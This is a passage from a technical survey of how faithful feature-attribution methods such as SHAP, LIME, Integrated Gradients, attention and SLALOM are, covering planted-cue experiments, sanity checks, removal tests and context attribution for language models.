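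For these networks, the region where the artefact can appear should receive nearly all the weight. Zhou and colleagues calculated the region's share of the total absolute weight for the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP. None of the methods consistently gave the region close to 100%. SHAP did best, giving it an average of 69% when it covered 40% of the picture. Randomly scattered weights would give it 40%.

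This is a strict measure. Suppose a watermark covers 5% of a picture and each of its pixels gets 20 times the weight of any other pixel. A viewer would notice the watermark at once, but its share of the total weight would be only 51%, because the small weights elsewhere add up.

Other results count more clearly against the methods. The artefact's share should have risen during training as the networks came to rely on it, but it rose consistently only for SHAP on watermarks. The methods were also often better at showing that a watermark was present than at showing that its absence had led to a negative answer. LIME, for example, can easily hide a watermark but has trouble adding one.

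In another experiment, each picture kept its original label with probability r, so the species again helped to predict the label. If we use the Shapley formula to divide a perfect classifier's accuracy between the artefact and the rest of the picture, the artefact should get at least 1.5 − r of the credit, which is 70% when r is 0.8. SHAP's weights for watermarks fell clearly as r rose, but its weights for the other artefacts did not.

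Zhou and colleagues also tested attention weights, which determine how much of each word's information a network passes on and which some people therefore read as an explanation. They gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. An LSTM with attention learned this pattern and predicted the labels with more than 97% accuracy. The articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention.

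They advise developers to train a model that is guaranteed to use a known cue, and to check that their chosen method finds that cue before using the method to explain a real model.

### Planting the cue in text

On text, one very simple method did much better. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted artificial words in film reviews and Wikipedia comments, then trained an LSTM and BERT, an early transformer, on them. The planted words determined the label by one of three rules: a single word gives the label, that word counts only if a second word is also present, or both words are always present and their order gives the label.

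The networks got at least 99.7% right on texts where only the planted rule gave the label. Networks trained without the planted words got 50%. This is good evidence that the planted words decided the answer.

Bastings and colleagues then checked whether these words were at the top of each list. For a rule that uses two words, a score of 0.5 means that on average one of the top two words in the list was correct. The table gives the scores for short film-review sentences.

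| Method | BERT: one word | BERT: word in context | BERT: order | LSTM: one word | LSTM: word in context | LSTM: order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient (length) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| LIME (3,000 altered copies) | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

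The plain gradient is almost perfect for BERT but finds only about half of the words in the LSTM's two-word rules. Gradient × Input does much better on the LSTM than on BERT. A method's success on one network is therefore weak evidence that it will work on another. A test with a single planted word can also be too easy.

The scores also depend on details that a user may never see. A word enters these networks as a long row of numbers, each with its own slope, and the slopes have to be combined into one weight. The table uses the square root of the sum of their squares. If we average the slopes instead, positive and negative ones cancel, and BERT's score for the one-word rule falls from 0.99 to about 0.4.

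For Integrated Gradients, the choice of baseline matters just as much. In short sentences, the score for BERT's one-word rule was 0.29 with a baseline of zeros, 0.71 with the mask token, which stands for a hidden word, and 0.79 with the padding token, which fills empty space. In reviews about ten times as long, the padding token scored lowest, at 0.28, while zeros scored 0.59 and the mask token scored 0.99.

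A list can get a perfect score without containing the rule. A list that puts both words of the ordered pair at the top scores 1 but doesn't show that their order matters. The gradient's length is also never negative, so it can't show which label a word favours. Bastings and colleagues acknowledge that such lists reveal neither a model's logic nor its interactions. They also tested only one trained copy of each network.

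### Cues that nobody suspects

In these experiments, the researchers know which factor to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, study the case of an engineer who hasn't been told that the model she receives relies on a hospital tag to read X-rays.

Researchers trained networks to estimate age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. In some training sets, every picture in one class had an added cue, which was a tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a network as relying on the cue if adding it to other pictures changed the network's answer to that class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it did so less than 10% of the time.

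The team compared each heatmap with an ideal one that highlights only the cue. They used a measure of visual similarity on which identical pictures score 1 and unrelated ones score close to 0. The table gives the results for pictures with a tag. Guided backpropagation is a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network.

| Method | Hand X-rays, network relies on tag | Hand X-rays, network ignores tag | Dogs, network relies on tag | Dogs, network ignores tag |
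|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The methods seem to work on networks that rely on the tag, but the heatmaps of networks that ignore it often look much the same. For dogs, the plain gradient matches the ideal heatmap better when the network ignores the tag. Some of this similarity may arise because both heatmaps are mostly blank. Even so, an engineer who sees a highlighted tag can't safely conclude that the network uses it. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* likewise reports that some methods are prone to false positives. All the methods performed poorly with the blurred background, even when the network relied on it.

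The ideal heatmap may be too simple, because the network may use the bones as well as the tag. The 85% test shows only that the tag is enough to change the answer. *AttributionLab* (2023) avoids such doubts by using a fully synthetic test environment, but acknowledges that this may look primitive compared with networks trained on real data.

The researchers also considered an engineer who has only pictures without the tag. They compared the heatmaps of a network that relied on the tag with those of a normal one and concluded that the methods don't reveal the problem. This seems almost unavoidable, since a heatmap can hardly highlight a tag that isn't in the picture. For three of the four methods, the two networks' heatmaps were quite different, with similarities of 0.32 to 0.42. But the engineer has only one network, and even with both she couldn't tell from the difference that a tag was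 the cause.

Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). For a classifier that relied on a planted cue, the median rating was 4 without an explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad, whether or not the researchers had warned participants about such cues. SmoothGrad seems to have made people more cautious, but it didn't lead them to reject the model. The median was 2 only among people who had been warned and used TCAV, which measures a model's reliance on a concept chosen in advance.

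The team concludes that, in practice, attribution can confirm that a model relies on a visible cue if the user already suspects the cue and has pictures that contain it. *Explainer Divergence Scores* (2022) disputes the more general pessimism about post-hoc explanations. It proposes a different way to measure whether an explanation can reveal an unknown cue and argues that some may be effective.

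### Scrambling the network

A heatmap that explains a network should change if we destroy what the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this by replacing the parameters of trained image networks with random numbers, one layer after another from the output backwards. It also compared the heatmaps of properly trained networks with those of networks trained on randomly shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise.

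The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests, because their heatmaps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation failed, both alone and combined with Grad-CAM. Its heatmaps barely changed even when the whole network was random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a model.

With Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised several groups of layers, although many pixel weights had changed sign. The new heatmap still resembled the old one if we ignored the signs, but with the signs included, their rank correlation fell to about zero almost immediately. The outline survives even when the slopes are random because, with a black baseline, both methods give a black background zero weight.

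These results help explain why guided backpropagation was best at finding the hospital tag and also had the most false alarms. A tag has sharp edges, and a method that mostly traces edges will highlight the tag whether or not the network uses it.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the results of the sanity check depend on the task and the data. If a picture contains one object on a plain background, a good explanation and an edge detector will both highlight the object, so similar heatmaps don't prove that the method ignores the network. The paper uses pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, only one of which determines the label. It compares a network trained to recognise the digit with one trained to recognise the shape and with a random network. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation pass this version, so the paper finds no reason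 to prefer one to the other based on this test.

The way researchers scramble the parameters also matters, according to *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021). In its experiments, methods that leave the gradient unmodified during backpropagation, including DeepLIFT, were sensitive to scrambling. But the paper suggests that random parameters may make a network's function less smooth and its gradients noisier. If so, the noise could change a heatmap even if the heatmap had never explained the trained network well.

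Researchers still use the original test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new image model and takes the low similarity between explanations before and after scrambling as a sign that the highlighted regions are the ones the model uses. But passing the test shows only that an explanation depends on the model in some way. If our lender replaced the points in its scorecard with random numbers, every list we computed for our applicant would change, including the one that wrongly implied she would still be refused with two fewer missed payments. Failing a well-designed scrambling test is still a good reason to distrust a method.

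### Removing the features with the largest weights

In a removal test, researchers delete the features at the top of a list and measure how much the model's output changes. They consider the list more faithful when the output changes more. The test needs neither a planted cue nor a second network.

Zhou and colleagues point out that this fails when one factor can replace another, as under the OR rule, where either a guarantor or collateral is enough. If an applicant has both, removing one doesn't change the decision, so whichever factor is removed first is scored as useless.

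The model's answer may also change because the damaged input is strange, whatever the missing words meant. A review without its ten most important words is out-of-distribution, meaning it is unlike anything in the model's training data. How we damage the input also affects which method scores best, as Han and colleagues found when they compared setting features to zero with adding noise.

In 2019, Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They remove the top-ranked features from both the training and test data, then train a new model on what is left. Because the new model has learned from damaged inputs, a fall in its accuracy probably means the missing features contained information useful for the task.

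But retraining tests a new model, and the explanation was about the old one. Suppose a network predicts perfectly from x₁ alone while x₂ carries the same information. A correct list gives all the weight to x₁. When we remove x₁ and retrain, the new network uses x₂ and is just as accurate, so the correct list fails the test. As Zhou and colleagues note, different features often lead to the same accuracy. Retraining can therefore show only whether the data contain a replacement for a feature, not whether the original network used it.

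### Removal tests on language models

A newer approach removes words at random, with probabilities that depend on their weights. The method first scales the weights to lie between 0 and 1. A word with a weight of 0.8 then has an 80% chance of staying, and if it goes, zeros replace the numbers that represent it. To measure the effect, researchers compare the model's probabilities for the next token before and after, p and q, using the Hellinger distance:

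H = √( Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)² / 2 ).

The sufficiency score is high if keeping only the words with large weights preserves the prediction, and the comprehensiveness score is high if removing those words changes it. Both scores are relative to the change from replacing the whole text with zeros. The change in a prediction is 0 when the probabilities before and after are identical and 1 when they don't overlap.

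Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a flaw in testing a method by keeping the words it weights heavily and checking whether the prediction survives. A method that gives every word a large weight keeps more of the text, so the prediction survives for that reason alone. On film reviews with the language model Llama, random weights scored 0.132 for sufficiency, where higher is better, compared with 0.089 for Integrated Gradients, but they kept 80 words on average compared with 18.

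Their solution is to raise every weight sᵢ to a power α, chosen so that each method keeps the same expected share π of the m words:

(1/m) Σ sᵢ^α = π.

They repeated the test for shares from 5% to 95% and combined the results. They used small versions of two open models, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, on film reviews, yes-or-no questions about a passage, and tasks in which the model writes text. They also tested Llama with 70 billion parameters.

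With this correction, every method beat random weights on average for sufficiency, but not every method did so for comprehensiveness. The table shows the averages for the largest model.

| Method | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.619 | 0.416 |
| Plain gradient | 0.603 | 0.385 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.601 | 0.366 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.595 | 0.372 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.593 | 0.420 |
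| Value Zeroing | 0.593 | 0.378 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.590 | 0.370 |
| Random weights | 0.510 | 0.377 |

Removing the words that Integrated Gradients, Gradient × Input or DeepLIFT ranked highly changed the model's prediction slightly less than removing words at random. This may be partly because a hostile review usually contains more than one hostile remark, and any one of them may be enough to produce the same prediction.

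Even on sufficiency, Huang and Chan report that the methods beat random weights only when more than about half of the words remain. They can't tell whether the model needs that much context or the lists rank the wrong words highest.

Huang and Chan developed Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with attention, and there is reason for some caution about its lead. They tried five settings for the number of layers it uses and kept the best for each model and dataset. For one of the two smaller models, its lead in comprehensiveness also depends on the dataset of yes-or-no questions, where the scores are several times higher than on the other datasets. Without that dataset, its average drops from first place to behind attention, Value Zeroing and DeepLIFT.

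The older test, which deletes words in order of their weights, ranks the methods differently. With the smaller Llama, Value Zeroing did best on average. This is unsurprising because Value Zeroing computes each weight by zeroing a word and measuring the effect, which is nearly what the test does. On film reviews, deleting the words that Integrated Gradients ranked highest reversed the model's answer less often than deleting random words (scores of 0.169 and 0.177). On yes-or-no questions, deleting them reversed the answer more often than deleting random words (0.285 and 0.229).

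Huang and Chan acknowledge that their corrected test still gives the model unnatural input, since no real text contains words made of zeros. When they also fixed the model's attention at its original values, so that removing a word couldn't redirect attention to others, there was still no clearly best method for comprehensiveness. All of these models are open and much smaller than the leading commercial ones, for which outside researchers usually can't compute gradients or attention.

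It is therefore hard to recommend one method for language models in general. Sarpong and Commey note that evaluations on the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful. Testing far more widely may be part of the solution. In *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, Sanchez and Yu (2026) observe that researchers often validate interpretation methods on only a handful of examples, whereas they used to test predictive models on dozens of datasets. Sanchez and Yu want interpretation methods tested on at least dozens of varied tasks, including realistic ones with known correct answers.

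## How well does an additive list describe a language model?

Tests of attribution on language models mostly compare one list with another, so they don't show whether any list of separate weights could describe what a transformer does with a text. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, argue that none can, because attention computes an average rather than the sum that an additive list describes.

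### Attention takes an average

For each token, attention computes a row of numbers, the value vector, and a score s for how much the token matters. It turns the scores into shares,

αⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σ exp(sₖ),

which are positive and always add up to one. The result is Σ αⱼvⱼ, a weighted average of the value vectors.

Suppose a text consists of the single word "perfect". That word gets the whole share, so the average is its own vector. If the text is "perfect perfect" or "perfect perfect perfect", each copy gets an equal share, and the average is still the same vector. The rest of the network therefore receives the same input and gives the same output. For these three texts, an additive model would give b + w, b + 2w and b + 3w, which differ unless the weight w is zero.

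Leemann and colleagues prove this for every model of the form

F = b + w₁(t₁) + w₂(t₂) + …,

where tᵢ is the word in place i and its weight may depend on its place. If any word has a nonzero weight anywhere after the first place, no choice of parameters makes a single-layer transformer equal this sum on all texts up to its maximum length. The only exceptions are functions that are constant or depend on the first word alone.

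More layers do not help, because the first layer gives every copy of "perfect" the same representation, however many copies there are. The second layer, like the first, therefore receives identical inputs for every copy. This also holds for models like GPT-2, where a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

The proof leaves out word position. Real transformers add position information to each token, which lets them distinguish one copy of a word from three. Leemann and colleagues argue that this makes little practical difference, because the later parts of the network would have to undo the averaging for every possible text, and the number of texts grows exponentially with length. That seems too pessimistic, because a network with access to the text's length could multiply the average by it to get the sum, and the same operation works for every text. BERT also puts the same marker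 at the start of every text, so its input never consists only of copies of one word, and the length can be inferred from the marker's share of the attention.

The result also depends on comparing texts of different lengths. If a tool replaces words with a mask token instead of deleting them, the length stays fixed, and a transformer that attends equally to every word can compute a sum. So the theorem shows that attention alone cannot sum the contributions of words as a text grows, but we need experiments to find out whether real models learn to compute such sums.

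### Training transformers on a sum

Leemann and colleagues invented a language of ten words, each with a fixed value. "Perfect" had a value of 1.5, "best" 1 and "good" 0.6. "Worst", "bad" and "ok" had the corresponding negative values, and "the", "we", "movie" and "watch" had a value of zero. In random texts of about 15 words, the values added up to the log odds of a positive label. The team trained BERT, DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) and GPT-2 on these texts, with position information included, and then gave the models texts that repeated "perfect" more and more often.

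The correct output rises by 1.5 with each copy. All three transformers gave almost constant outputs, even with extra layers, while simple networks without attention followed the increase well. KernelSHAP should have given every copy a weight of 1.5, but for BERT and GPT-2 the weights were too high in short texts and too low in long ones. We would expect this pattern if a nearly constant output is divided among more copies as the text gets longer.

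A text that repeats "perfect" ten times is unlike anything in the training data, so the flat outputs could partly reflect unfamiliar input. But the team also reports a four-layer BERT's outputs for texts of one and two words. The table compares these outputs with those of an additive model that can give a word a different weight when it comes second, and with a plain average of the two words' separate outputs.

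| Text | BERT | Additive model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| perfect | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| perfect perfect | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| worst | −2.6 | −2.6 | −2.6 |
| worst worst | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.6 |
| worst perfect | 0.0 | −2.6 | −0.05 |

The additive model can match the first four rows only if a second word adds almost nothing. It then wrongly predicts that "perfect" makes no difference after "worst", when "perfect" actually cancels "worst" almost completely. The average is nearly right in every row.

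### A value and an importance for each word

Leemann and colleagues therefore propose a surrogate that averages. SLALOM, short for Softmax-Linked Additive Log Odds Model, gives each word two numbers, a value v and an importance s:

F(t) = Σ αᵢ v(tᵢ), with αᵢ = exp(s(tᵢ)) / Σ exp(s(tⱼ)).

The value is the output for the word on its own. The importance determines how much the word counts when it has company.

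Suppose "fine" has a value of +1 and an importance of 0, while "dreadful" has a value of −3 and an importance of 1.1. Since exp(0) = 1 and exp(1.1) ≈ 3, "fine" gets a quarter of the attention and "dreadful" three quarters. The output is 1 for "fine" alone and 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × (−3) = −2 for "fine, dreadful", so adding "dreadful" lowers it by 3. A second "dreadful" lowers it by only another 0.43, because the average is already close to −3.

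We can recover both numbers by running the model on very short texts. Single words give the values. The output for a pair then gives the first word's share:

α = (F(a, b) − F(b)) / (F(a) − F(b)).

For "dreadful" and "fine" this is (−2 − 1)/(−3 − 1) = 0.75. If the model follows the formula, a vocabulary of n words takes 2n − 1 runs. Leemann and colleagues also show how to set a transformer's parameters so that it computes any SLALOM exactly.

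SLALOM described transformers' outputs better than a linear surrogate did, even when the transformers were trained on the additive language. Its squared error was 53% to 72% lower for BERT, depending on the number of layers, but only 11% to 34% lower for GPT-2.

If "not" and "bad" both have negative values, SLALOM cannot give "not bad" a positive output, because it averages the values and an average cannot exceed the highest of them. A surrogate with a separate term for the pair could give it a positive output. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that SLALOM does not cover the meaning of phrases or clauses.

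### Predicting outputs and ranking words

Leemann and colleagues removed up to ten random tokens from real reviews and used each explanation to predict how much the model's output would change. SLALOM-fidel, a version of their method, had up to 70% less squared error than the next best method, a form of layer-wise relevance propagation adapted to transformers. LIME, KernelSHAP and the other additive methods performed about equally well, which may mean that a sum can't predict these changes any better.

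Some of SLALOM-fidel's lead may come from the data it was fitted to. The team fitted it to copies of the review with at most five tokens missing, which closely resemble the test copies. Han and colleagues showed with other methods that an explanation tends to do well on the kind of change used to compute it. The fairest comparison would be with an additive surrogate fitted to the same copies.

The lead disappears when the task is to rank the words. The team deleted words in order of their weights. They also ran an insertion test, adding the words with the largest weights first and measuring how soon the model reached its original answer. The table gives averages over BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2. SLALOM-eff is a faster version fitted to pairs of words from the review.

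| Method | Film reviews, insertion (lower is better) | Film reviews, deletion (higher is better) | Restaurant reviews, deletion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.032 | 0.868 | 0.854 |
| SLALOM-fidel | 0.032 | 0.866 | 0.687 |
| SLALOM-eff | 0.049 | 0.852 | 0.801 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.041 | 0.850 | 0.788 |
| LIME | 0.094 | 0.731 | 0.663 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.502 | 0.172 | 0.247 |
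| Plain gradient | 0.537 | 0.156 | 0.271 |

SHAP ties with SLALOM-fidel on film reviews and clearly beats it on restaurant reviews. These tests use only the ranking of the words by weight. Multiplying every weight in a list by ten would leave its score unchanged but make its predictions of the output useless. A list can therefore be good enough to find the words that matter most and still be wrong about how much the output would change without them.

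The ranking tests may also slightly underrate SLALOM, because they require one number per word. Leemann and colleagues use v · exp(s), which they describe as proportional to the slope of the output when a word fades out. But their derivation gives the slope as αᵢ(vᵢ − F), which in general ranks words in the same order as v · exp(s) only when the output F is close to zero. In the example above, the slopes for "fine" and "dreadful" are +0.75 and −0.75, while v · exp(s) gives +1 and −9.

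The two separate numbers can still help someone check a model. In a BERT trained on film reviews, the team looked for words with high importance and strongly negative values, and found several that are not obviously negative, such as "somehow", "maybe" and "however". With four small edits, including adding some of these words, they changed the model's classification of a review from positive to negative while leaving the review's meaning essentially unchanged.

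### Which passage did the answer come from?

People often give a language model several documents and want to know which one its answer came from. Finding out is called context attribution, and its features are usually sentences or passages instead of single tokens. ContextCite, which Benjamin Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, does this with an additive list. It removes sets of passages, measures how probable the original answer is without them, and fits a sparse linear surrogate, which gives most passages a weight of zero.

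The averaging in attention does not make such a list hopeless. If SLALOM describes the model, removing a set of words that together hold a share A of the attention lowers the output by

Σ αᵢ(vᵢ − F) / (1 − A),

where the sum runs over the removed words. The numerator is additive, and only the division by 1 − A is not. If the removed words hold 5% of the attention, a list based on the numerator is about 5% off. If they hold half, the true effect is twice what the list predicts. An additive list should therefore work reasonably well for removing a few minor passages from a long prompt and badly for removing most of it.

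Real models are more complicated than SLALOM, however. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) object that surrogates like ContextCite's have no formal guarantee of accuracy for modern models and can fail when passages interact. They aim only to estimate the effect of removing each part of the prompt on its own. Measuring these effects directly takes one run per part, which is a lot of computation for a long prompt.

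The method fades each part out gradually by masking the attention to it, which makes the output a smooth function of the fading. One backward pass through the network gives the slopes for all parts at once. The method estimates the remaining terms of the function's Taylor expansion from random mixtures of fading, and it directly measures the few parts with the largest expected errors.

This works if the model is "stable", meaning that the terms shrink quickly. For every B > 0 and every degree r, the size of the degree-r term must satisfy

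‖T⁽ʳ⁾‖ ≤ α(B) / Bʳ,

where the bound α(B) does not grow with the length of the prompt. The number of runs needed for an error of about ε is then proportional to

√log(1/ε) / ε.

This formula does not include the prompt's length, so a prompt of 100,000 tokens needs no more runs than one of 10,000 for the same accuracy. Each run takes more computation than an ordinary one because it also computes derivatives. Liaw and colleagues prove that no algorithm with the same kind of access to the model can do better by more than a constant factor.

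In tests of the method on a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 and a small retrieval task, the terms shrank in a way consistent with stability. The guarantee depends on how a part fades out, because some ways violate the condition and researchers have not agreed on a standard one. It also covers only single removals, so a user can't add up the entries for two passages to find out what happens without both.

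### Passages that repeat one another

Search results often repeat a fact. If two passages both state it, removing only one changes little, as under the OR rule, so a list made by removing one passage at a time gives both a weight near zero. Random removals include cases where both passages are missing, so a surrogate fitted to them gives weight to both and correctly identifies them as sources. But it wrongly predicts that removing just one would make the answer less likely.

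Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, want explanations that give little credit to repeated information. In their example, someone asks the way to a café. Two people tell her to turn left, a third tells her to take the second right, and she turns left. In their view, a good explanation gives most of the credit to the first adviser and almost none to the second, who added no new information.

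Their method, RISE, scores each passage by how much information it provides about the output beyond what all the other passages provide:

Δᵢ = I(Cᵢ; T | all other passages),

where I is conditional mutual information, Cᵢ is the passage and T is the output. It then divides each score by the total. But this definition does not give the answer they want for the café, because the first adviser adds nothing either once we know what the second one said. They prove this themselves, showing that two exact duplicates both score zero. They also claim that adding a redundant passage leaves the scores of the original passages unchanged, which contradicts the result about duplicates. If we add a copy of a useful passage, the useful passage's score falls to zero.

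The experiments are weak evidence for RISE. They tested GPT-2 on questions about short texts, with duplicated, paraphrased or overlapping passages that left the answer unchanged. On a measure of how much credit is split between duplicates, where lower is better, attention scored 0.29, RISE scored 0.50, and removing one passage at a time scored 0.73. In another test with 30 examples, RISE did much better than attention, but its average scores were the same as those from removing one passage at a time.

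Sengupta and colleagues also give an example where removal assigns 92% of the credit to the user's question, because the model can hardly answer without it. That is correct but useless to someone who wants to compare sources. The simple solution is to keep the question in place and weight only the documents. The method of Liaw and colleagues can help with repetition. It works for any division of the prompt into parts, so a user who knows that two passages repeat each other can treat them as one part and remove them together.

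### Explaining text that the model is still writing

A classifier gives one output, but a language model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, points out that "explaining the output" can therefore mean several things. In his example, a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If every earlier token can receive weight, an explanation of "noir" may point mainly to "Le chien est", because those words help predict what comes next. If only the prompt can receive weight, the explanation points to "black".

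Nguyen proposes that every list should come with a "contract" that states five things:

- the score it explains, such as a token's probability
- what it holds fixed
- which output it concerns
- how the model generates its text
- which features can receive weight

He tested the effect of these choices with Integrated Gradients on OLMoE, an open language model, using 120 factual questions and answers of up to 16 tokens. When every token could receive weight, the model's own earlier words got 29% of the total absolute weight, the question got 25%, and the system prompt got 10%. The remaining 36% went to the tokens that format the conversation, much of it to the marker at the start of the text, which carries no content.

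Concluding from this list that the model relied more on its own words than on the question would be what Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy. Suppose a summary contains an invented fact, and most of the weight for it falls on the preceding words of the summary. The list shows which words helped to predict the next one, but the source document may still have contributed to the error because it also influenced those preceding words.

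When Nguyen held the model's own words fixed and gave weights only to the prompt tokens, the ranking of those tokens changed. The rank correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.63, and on average only 56% of the top five tokens were the same. The ranking also changed depending on whether Nguyen used a token's probability or the logarithm of that probability. The two resulting rankings had a correlation of only 0.47, even though a probability and its logarithm always rank possible next words identically.

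Holding the earlier words fixed can hide a document's influence. If a document leads the model to begin its answer with "No", and the rest follows from that word, an explanation of a later token will miss most of the document's influence. Explaining the probability of the whole answer avoids this problem because that probability includes the "No". Nguyen classifies ContextCite as a method that explains the whole answer.

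OLMoE also shows that a list can rank tokens usefully even when its weights do not add up. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of many small sub-networks. The choice of sub-networks can change suddenly along the path from the baseline to the input, and Integrated Gradients does not account for such jumps. The weights should have added up to the change in the output, but the typical discrepancy was 56% of that change with 20 steps along the path, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. Keeping the choice of sub-networks fixed reduced it to 17% with 200 steps. Even without this fix, ranking the tokens by weight did better than a random order for 91% of the explained tokens in a deletion test and 78% in an insertion test.

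### Answers that vary from run to run

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. The Shapley value assumes that each combination of features has one fixed output. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) examines what happens when this assumption fails.

With two features, the Shapley weights are

φ₁ = ½[v(1) − v(∅)] + ½[v(1, 2) − v(2)]
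φ₂ = ½[v(2) − v(∅)] + ½[v(1, 2) − v(1)].

When we add the weights, v(1) cancels because it appears once with a plus and once with a minus. But if we run the model again for each appearance, and get 0.8 the first time and 0.6 the second, 0.1 remains. The weights no longer add up to the difference between the full output and the baseline.

Storing the first answer for each combination and reusing it restores the guarantee. With ten features, it also reduces the number of runs from 10,240 to 1,024. But Naudot and colleagues warn that it may lead users to think the model is less random than it is. Averaging several answers for each combination makes the weights more stable, although without storage they still may not add up exactly.

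Storage doesn't remove the noise from the weights either. Naudot and colleagues state that a feature gets zero weight if adding it never changes the observed output. An irrelevant symptom in a medical prompt would rarely meet that condition, because the answers with and without it are separate random draws and would often differ by chance. In their experiment, they asked GPT-4.1 mini to name a disease from a list of symptoms and measured how similar each answer was to the answer for the full list. A weight could therefore reflect a change of wording as well as a change of diagnosis.

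Anyone who can read the model's probabilities can avoid most of this by fixing one answer and measuring its probability after each removal, because that calculation involves no random choice of tokens. Users of commercial models that return only text have to run the model repeatedly and compare the answers.

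## Do lists that include combinations of factors do better?

An additive list has no entry for an effect that two factors have only together. The obvious fix is to give each such combination its own entry. Under the rule that missed payments count only when income is below $45,000, the longer list for our applicant looks like this.

| Entry | Points |
|---|---|
| Income | −20 |
| Missed payments | 0 |
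| Credit history | −8 |
| Income together with missed payments | −20 |

The entries add up to −48, the gap between her score and the average applicant's. To find what would happen if a factor returned to its average, we drop every entry that contains it. She would gain 20 points with an average number of missed payments and 40 with an average income. Both answers are right, while the Shapley list (−30, −10, −8) gives the wrong answer in both cases. The longer list still depends on the baseline, and it doesn't include the $45,000 threshold.

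### Where the larger effects go

A list of three features and all their combinations has at most seven entries. With 100 features, there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, so a list can have 5,050 entries if it stops at pairs and 166,750 if it stops at groups of three. Any practical list has to limit the size of the groups it includes, and whoever makes it has to decide how to handle the joint effects of larger groups.

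Suppose a lender gives one point to applicants who have a guarantor, collateral and a steady job, and zero to everyone else. The score is entirely a joint effect of the three factors. If the list includes no combinations larger than pairs, the three main definitions treat this effect differently.

| Definition | Each factor | Each pair | Sum of all entries | Predicted output with one factor | With two |
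|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2.5 | 1/3 | 7/6 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 | −1/6 | 1/6 |
| True output | | | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the Shapley interaction index, the entry for a pair of factors is how much one factor's Shapley value changes when the other is always present rather than always absent. This is easy to interpret for a single pair, but the entries overlap, so they don't add up to the output.

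*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) makes the entries add up again by averaging over the orders in which features can be added, as the Shapley value does. Entries with fewer features than the maximum keep their exact separate or joint effects. The effects of groups too large for the list go entirely to the entries of the maximum size, a property that *Technical Note* (2020) calls interaction distribution.

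*Faith-Shap* (2022) instead defines the entries as the best fit to the outputs for all combinations of factors, using KernelSHAP's weighting and requiring an exact match when no factors or all factors are present. It proves that only this weighting gives a fit that satisfies linearity, symmetry, dummy and completeness, extended to groups. In the example, its squared error is half that of Shapley–Taylor, but it gives each individual factor a negative entry, although no factor ever lowers the output.

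All three definitions give ordinary Shapley values if the list includes only single features. Faith-Shap seems better for predicting outputs, and Shapley–Taylor for reading off the effects of small groups of features.

### Finding the large effects without trying them all

In a review that contains "Her acting never fails to impress", additive methods give positive weights to "never" and "fails" separately. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that finds the pair and works on inputs with about 1,000 features. The method relies on the observation that only a few combinations strongly influence a language model's output.

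SPEX masks the input in thousands of patterns and runs the model on each masked copy. It records a label's score for a classifier, or the probability of the original answer for generated text. It then writes these outputs as the same kind of sum we used to calculate the additive share of an AND rule. Each term's sign depends on whether an odd or even number of its features are present.

SPEX chooses the patterns in groups of 256 so that the terms' coefficients fall into 256 buckets. It can measure only the total in each bucket, but most coefficients are close to zero, so a bucket often contains just one large coefficient. To identify that coefficient's combination of words, SPEX repeats the measurements with certain words switched in every pattern, from present to masked or the reverse. The bucket's total changes sign if the combination contains an odd number of the switched words.

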